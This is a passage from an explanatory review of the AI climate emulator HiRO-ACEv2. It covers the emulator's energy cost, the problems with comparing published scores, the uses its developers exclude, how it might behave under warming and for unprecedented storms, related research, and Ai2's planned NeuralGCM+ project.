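A regional physics model needs no training and calculates a full set of variables, including temperature and vertical wind. Its storms develop continuously because it calculates each time step from the previous one. But it inherits the errors of the global model that drives it.

For a single project, a regional model can also use less energy than building an AI system from scratch. Simulating ten years of one 16-by-16-degree region near the equator would take about 5 GJ, assuming the same energy use per square kilometre as X-SHiELD. The X-SHiELD run and training for HiRO-ACE took about 828 GJ. The AI system uses less energy in total only after about 1,800 region-years, for example 100 years in each of 18 regions. Since HiRO-ACEv2 already exists, the regional model's main advantages are now its extra variables and its continuity in time.

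### Why the published scores don't settle which is best

Each team compares its system with a different reference. HiROv2's 3% error is relative to X-SHiELD, GenFocal's cyclone statistics to ERA5, and cBottle's fine detail to ICON. A system that matches its reference perfectly could still be less realistic than one with a larger error relative to a more realistic reference.

Extremes also depend on the size of the grid cells. Suppose rain falls at 1,000 mm a day over a square 16 km wide and nowhere else. On a 3 km grid, some cells show the full 1,000 mm. A 25 km cell containing the whole square shows about 410 mm. Both values are correct, but one-in-a-million rain rates from the two grids can't be compared directly. Averaging time has a similar effect, and HiRO-ACEv2 averages rain over six hours.

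*CORDEX-ML-Bench* found that computing costs differ by one to two orders of magnitude between models, but cautions that these figures are approximate because the teams used different code and hardware. It recommends that future studies report computing cost alongside accuracy.

A fair test would run all the systems over the same period, average their output to the coarsest grid among them, and compare it with observations that none of them was trained on. AIMIP, a project that Gavin describes, compares AI emulators of the atmosphere, but so far only those based on ERA5, which excludes HiRO-ACEv2 because it was trained on X-SHiELD. AIMIP also tests how emulators respond to uniformly warmer oceans, and Gavin reports that their responses vary widely and are mostly unreliable.

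## Use in a warmer climate and for events beyond the training data

Ai2 does not offer HiRO-ACEv2 for projecting climate change. HiROv2 was trained only on X-SHiELD's simulated weather for 2014 to 2022, and the last stage of the coarse emulator's training used the same nine years. The model card and the technical report therefore exclude several uses.

| Use | Developers' reason for excluding it |
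|---|---|
| A warmer future or a cooler past | Neither network is expected to work with sea temperatures or carbon dioxide levels outside the training years' range |
| Adding detail to ERA5 or to another climate model | HiROv2 works only with coarse weather that resembles X-SHiELD's |
| Weather forecasting | The coarse emulator learned from simulations, not from reconstructions of real weather |
| Single runs much longer than nine years | The results may not be independent, representative samples of X-SHiELD's weather |

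The second exclusion means that a researcher cannot give HiROv2 the ERA5 map of Hurricane Katrina and expect a reliable 3 km reconstruction, because the same coarse map may correspond to different fine detail in ERA5 than in X-SHiELD. Ai2 also says that it tested the coarse emulator less rigorously than the version of ACE2 trained on ERA5, and that it can't comment on how well the emulator simulates variations in the stratosphere.

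### Large ensembles from nine years of data

The last exclusion in the table seems to conflict with the system's purpose. The model card contains a warning about runs significantly longer than nine years, but Kwa and colleagues present HiRO-ACEv2 as a way to generate large ensembles for studying extremes, and Ai2 recommends it for simulations of "10 years or more".

Users can heed the warning by running many ten-year simulations instead of one long one. The download supplies sea temperatures only for 2014 to 2023, so a longer run would have to jump from December 2023 back to January 2014. Ten-year runs avoid this jump and limit the damage from rare faults like the one that disrupted a 1,000-year run of ACE2S-SHiELD+, the network from which Ai2 made the coarse emulator.

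Splitting the simulation into many runs doesn't remove errors that all the runs share, and adding more runs only makes the emulator's own statistics more precise. Suppose a storm occurs once in 100 years in X-SHiELD, but the emulator produces it 20% too often. A thousand simulated years would contain about 12 such storms, and that number would typically vary by about 30% by chance. With 100,000 years, the chance error would shrink to about 3%, but the estimate would still be 20% too high.

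Some shared errors could come from chance in the training data. If X-SHiELD forms an average of ten cyclones of some very strong type every nine years, the nine training years could easily contain seven or thirteen. The emulator doesn't simply reproduce that count, because it also learned how weather develops from thousands of ordinary situations, including those in the SHiELD data. But it learned how the strongest storms behave in X-SHiELD from only a few examples.

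The supplied inputs also limit the ensemble, because every run that uses them has the same sequence of sea temperatures, including the El Niño of 2015–16. A hundred runs show a hundred ways the weather could have developed over that ocean, but not what would happen with a different decade of El Niños.

Kwa and colleagues present only five runs, so the ensemble of hundreds of runs that would make the system most useful is untested. Only ten years of X-SHiELD data are available to test it against.

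### How warming could change the fine detail

Statistical downscaling assumes stationarity, meaning that the relationship between coarse and fine weather stays the same. HiROv2 learned that relationship in one climate and could fail in two ways in a warmer one.

First, the coarse maps could be unlike any in the training data, for example because they contain heavier rain. A neural network's output for such inputs is hard to predict.

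Second, in a warmer climate, a coarse map like those in the training data could correspond to different fine-scale detail. For example, a 100 km cell might have rain at 1,000 mm a day over a tenth of its area and none elsewhere, for an average of 100 mm a day. If the rain in cloudbursts intensified by 6% per degree of warming, it would fall at 1,260 mm a day after four degrees. If it then covered only 8% of the cell, the average would still be about 100 mm a day. HiROv2 would receive the same rain input as before and tend to generate the old peak of 1,000 mm a day, which would be about 20% too low.

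HiROv2 is unlikely to distinguish a warmer climate from the one it was trained on because its inputs don't include temperature or humidity. It would still reproduce part of the change in rainfall, since heavier rain in the coarse map leads to heavier rain at 3 km. But it would miss any change in how concentrated the rain is within a coarse cell.

### How earlier coarse emulators responded to warming

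The coarse stage has a better record, although the evidence comes from emulators related to the one in HiRO-ACEv2. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) connected ACE2 to a slab ocean, a simple model that treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer. The layer warms or cools as heat flows in and out, so sea temperatures can respond to carbon dioxide instead of being prescribed.

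The emulator was trained on SHiELD simulations with carbon dioxide at one, two and four times its 1997 level, using 40 years of data for each, and tested at three times the 1997 level. Its errors in average surface temperature and rain were 74% and 70% smaller than those of a 400 km version of SHiELD. The heaviest daily rain, averaged over cells about 400 km wide, increased by about 6% per degree of global warming, as in the original model. At 100 km, however, the emulator too rarely produced the most extreme rain rates, those in the top millionth.

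The test at three times the 1997 carbon dioxide level required the emulator to interpolate between two climates in its training data. It did worse when the climate was changing. With carbon dioxide rising by 2% a year, it followed SHiELD's surface temperature and rain well, but its stratosphere changed in sudden jumps. When carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly, the emulated atmosphere switched almost immediately to the state it should have reached only after the ocean had warmed, with no physical source for the energy that this warming required.

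The cause was the training data, in which high carbon dioxide always came with a warm ocean. The network could therefore use carbon dioxide as an indicator of the whole climate without learning its separate effect. Clark and colleagues describe a similar problem in ACE2-SHiELD, an emulator trained only on historical conditions. When they raised sea temperatures by 4 °C and left carbon dioxide unchanged, the emulator warmed the air over the ocean only slightly and cooled the land, whereas both warm strongly in SHiELD.

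Gavin attributes such failures to emulators learning correlations and making predictions as if these will persist. He mentions unpublished results suggesting that emulators might learn causes better from simulations with nearly random changes, such as erratic sea temperatures, even though such changes don't occur in nature.

Clark and colleagues did much the same with carbon dioxide. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the sea warmed steadily by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days, the carbon dioxide level changed to a random value between a quarter and four times a central level. That central level was one, two or four times the 1997 value, so the highest possible concentration was 16 times that of 1997. The carbon dioxide level was therefore almost unrelated to the sea temperature, and the network had to learn their effects separately.

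The resulting emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, was trained on 30 years each of these simulations, historical conditions, and equilibrium climates at the three carbon dioxide levels. In the test with seas 4 °C warmer, the typical error in its temperature response was 0.22 °C. It also matched SHiELD's changes in heavy daily rain and warmed at the right rate after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. A network trained on the same amount of data without the random changes did clearly worse, so the improvement came mainly from the new simulations rather than the newer design.

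The training data for ACE2S-SHiELD+ included oceans as warm as those in the test, because the sea warmed by up to about 5 °C in the random simulations. But the data didn't include that combination of warming, carbon dioxide and the real sequence of sea temperatures. The model also has no inputs for methane or for aerosols (airborne particles such as soot), and sea ice doesn't respond to warming in its simulations.

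These two emulators reproduce the warming that SHiELD, coupled to a slab ocean, simulates when carbon dioxide increases, so Gavin's claim that no emulator yet has a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide is too broad. The claim is still a fair warning about HiRO-ACEv2, because its users prescribe the sea temperatures.

### What remains untested at 3 km

HiRO-ACEv2's coarse emulator began as ACE2S-SHiELD+, which responded correctly to warming. Ai2 then fine-tuned it on X-SHiELD data, which covers only a narrow range of carbon dioxide levels and ocean conditions. Neural networks often lose abilities that their latest training data doesn't require. No published test shows how much of the emulator's response to warming remains, and Ai2 advises users not to rely on it.

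How HiROv2 responds to warming is unknown, because ACE2-SOM and ACE2S-SHiELD+ were tested only at 100 km or coarser. HiRO-ACEv2 can produce plausible 3 km maps when given warmer sea temperatures, but a map can look plausible even if the rain has intensified by the wrong amount.

A perfect-prediction test on an X-SHiELD run with warmer seas would answer much of this without new training. It would separate changes in the coarse-to-fine relationship from errors in the coarse emulator. GFDL has run X-SHiELD with warmer seas before, but without the newer cloud formulas used in the training run, so the test would need new simulations to isolate the effect of warming.

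### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A long simulation of today's climate should also contain storms more extreme than any in the training data. Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model can learn about such storms from weaker ones.

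They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. From one copy of the data, they removed every map with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the maps and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 (the three highest categories). To check that any loss of skill didn't come from having less data, they removed a random quarter of the maps from another copy but kept all the strong cyclones. In two further copies, they removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four copies and five on the full data, 25 in all.

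The networks then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained on the full data, or on data with random maps removed, forecast the strengthening fairly well. In forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Their forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as the others', so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

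The training data included winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the networks predict strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones are powered by heat released in thunderstorms. Examples from another tropical ocean helped a great deal. Networks trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific still predicted strengthening there, and for 3 of the 13 test storms they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

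A follow-up study looked at the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the rain was about twice the highest value for the region in the training data, yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an October 2026 University of Chicago news item from the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, attributes the models' success to learning from other regions, which the researchers call "translocation". Rain that is unprecedented in Dubai is similar to rain elsewhere, and a global model can learn from those other cases.

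Newer models may also handle strong cyclones better than FourCastNet did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the European Centre's physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. The models' training data didn't exclude strong cyclones, so the result doesn't overturn Sun and colleagues' finding.

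### Thousands of simulated years

Forecast tests start from a real storm, whereas a climate emulator has to generate storms itself. For *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) generated 10,560 years of weather with the version of ACE2 trained on ERA5. Each of their 12 runs started from a different state, cycled 40 times through the ocean conditions of 2001 to 2022, and took about 36 hours on a single A100 GPU.

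Paciorek and Cooley compared the emulator's highest daily rainfall in each US grid cell with the highest in 83 years of ERA5. The two were similar in small samples of simulated years. In larger samples, the emulator's maximum rose above ERA5's, so the emulator is not limited to the highest rainfall in its training record. This is a modest achievement, since any reasonable simulation should break an 83-year record many times in 10,000 years. Breaking it at the right rate is harder, and they did not test whether the emulator does.

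The main question was how to estimate events too rare for the ensemble to show directly. The standard method, extreme value analysis, fits a formula to the highest values and extends it to rarer ones. For rain, fitting the formula to each year's maximum gave estimates for 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-10,000-year days that were much too high compared with direct counts from the ensemble. Using only the 499 wettest days in each cell gave estimates close to the counts. For rarer events, the standard error was mostly below 15% of the estimate, but this includes only chance error, not errors in the emulator itself.

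In 56% of cells, the fitted formula implied an upper limit to daily rainfall, while earlier studies mostly found none. The emulator may be making the heaviest rain too weak, or the earlier fits may have been biased because those studies had less data and had to include days with less extreme rain. The ensemble alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) tested the rate itself using PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to run for tens of thousands of years. They trained two emulators on 100 years of PlaSim output and compared them with another 92,000 years that the emulators had not seen. One emulator used a spherical Fourier neural operator, the design behind ACE, and the other used the design of the weather model Pangu.

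Both emulators produced events far rarer than any in their training data. Their 100 most extreme heat events over France had weather patterns similar to those in PlaSim's 100 most extreme, but the emulated frequencies were less reliable. The Pangu version consistently underestimated extremes because its small-scale variability was too weak. Both emulators had seasonal errors, apparently because they had no information about soil moisture, which affects how strongly the sun heats the ground.

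Adjusting the emulators' mean and standard deviation to match PlaSim's considerably improved their estimates of rare heatwaves. Although the estimated frequencies were imperfect, they were more accurate than those from extreme value analysis, a statistical method.

### Which findings carry over to HiRO-ACEv2

The results of Sun and colleagues are compatible with those of the PlaSim test because they concern different gaps in the training data. Sun and colleagues removed an entire class of storms, so their networks had no examples of a cyclone strengthening beyond Category 2. The PlaSim emulators were trained on the full range of weather that occurs in a century and only had to extrapolate somewhat beyond it. Heatwaves are also large and slow, while a cyclone's strengthening depends on processes near its centre.

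HiRO-ACEv2's training data has no such gap. At X-SHiELD's average rate, nine years contain nearly 700 cyclones across all oceans. A cyclone that strikes a particular city once in 1,000 years may be unprecedented there but have many counterparts elsewhere in the training data. The findings on learning from other regions are therefore encouraging, and they may apply especially well to HiROv2, which doesn't receive latitude or longitude and uses the same network everywhere. Terrain is an exception, since storms over the open Pacific provide little information about how rain falls on a particular mountain range.

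There is much less reason to trust HiRO-ACEv2 on a cyclone stronger than any in its nine years of training data worldwide. The coarse emulator would have to extrapolate to form the storm, and HiROv2 would have to extrapolate to get its peak winds right. HiROv2 already tends to underestimate peak winds in X-SHiELD's strongest cyclones. It matches X-SHiELD at the one-in-a-million level, but the training data contain hundreds of thousands of values that extreme, so the match doesn't show whether HiROv2 can simulate stronger storms.

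The PlaSim result on frequencies probably applies to the coarse emulator, which has the same basic design and also lacks soil moisture. The coarse emulator's random inputs largely correct the weak small-scale variability that affected the Pangu version. But it was trained on nine years of its target model's weather instead of 100, and PlaSim is much simpler than X-SHiELD. The correction that worked for heatwaves may not work for rain at 3 km, because cloudbursts are so far from the mean that matching the mean and standard deviation does little to constrain them.

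Researchers could repeat the experiment of Sun and colleagues with HiROv2 by removing the strongest tenth of cyclones from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it could still generate such storms from coarse maps. The data are public, so this wouldn't require another X-SHiELD run, and training the first version took only four days on eight GPUs.

Researchers can also find rare storms without simulating thousands of years. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to a weather model's starting conditions until the simulated Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, took a track like Hurricane Sandy's, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The method creates examples for emergency planning, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

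Running a physics-based model from the same starting point would be the best check on such a storm. X-SHiELD could simulate ten days in hours, but starting it from the coarse emulator's output would be difficult because the emulator describes the atmosphere with eight layers on a 100 km grid, and X-SHiELD needs 79 layers at 3 km.

### Planned training data and outputs

Kwa and colleagues plan to train on new X-SHiELD simulations, including one of a world 4 °C warmer. This would give HiRO examples of warm-climate storms at 3 km. For intermediate levels of warming, it would have to interpolate, as ACE2-SOM did successfully at 100 km.

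More data won't be enough if the downscaling model's inputs don't distinguish the two climates. Given the same coarse rain, wind and pressure from both, the model would generate a mixture of present-day and warm-climate detail. The developers also plan to add near-surface temperature as an output, which may solve this. In HiROv2, every output field also has a coarse version among the inputs. If they keep that arrangement, the model would be able to use coarse temperature to distinguish the climates.

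The other simulation they mention is an X-SHiELD run "nudged" to ERA5, meaning that the modellers keep pulling the simulated weather towards ERA5's reconstruction of the real weather. Large storms then occur on their real dates, while X-SHiELD supplies the fine detail. A downscaling model trained on this data could add detail to ERA5 itself. Researchers could then compare a generated hurricane with radar and station measurements of the real one, which they cannot do with the present system because its storms never happened.

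The developers also plan to add frozen precipitation. HiROv2 combines rain and snow in one field, so a user can't tell whether precipitation from a winter storm adds to a mountain snowpack or runs off at once. With temperature and snowfall at 3 km, the system could help estimate snowpack, which supplies water to dry regions in summer. Ai2 has given no dates for these changes.

### NeuralGCM+, a separate route to long-term projections

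On 4 November 2026, three weeks after releasing HiRO-ACEv2, Ai2 announced a project with Google to build NeuralGCM+, a model for projecting climate change. It will extend Google's NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. According to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026), the funding is about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, and the projections will range from five to 50 years.

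The hybrid design could help the model simulate a warmer climate because the equations of motion remain valid in any climate. The neural network also has a narrower task than ACE's because it handles each vertical column of air separately and doesn't have to learn how weather systems move around the globe. Ai2 thinks this may help in warmer conditions, but says reliable projections remain a task for future research. The neural network could still fail if clouds behave differently in a warmer world.

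Ai2 will connect the atmosphere to a model of the ocean and sea ice, so users won't have to prescribe sea temperatures as they do in HiRO-ACEv2. It also plans to test the model in warmer climates absent from its training data, using conventional climate models as the reference. One goal is to project rainfall and water supply in places such as the southwestern United States up to the middle of the century.

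NeuralGCM+ won't replace HiRO-ACEv2, because no 3 km output has been announced for it. The current HiROv2 couldn't add detail to NeuralGCM+'s projections either, since it works only on weather that resembles X-SHiELD's. To combine the two, Ai2 would need a downscaling model trained on warmer climates and a way to correct for differences between NeuralGCM+ and X-SHiELD.
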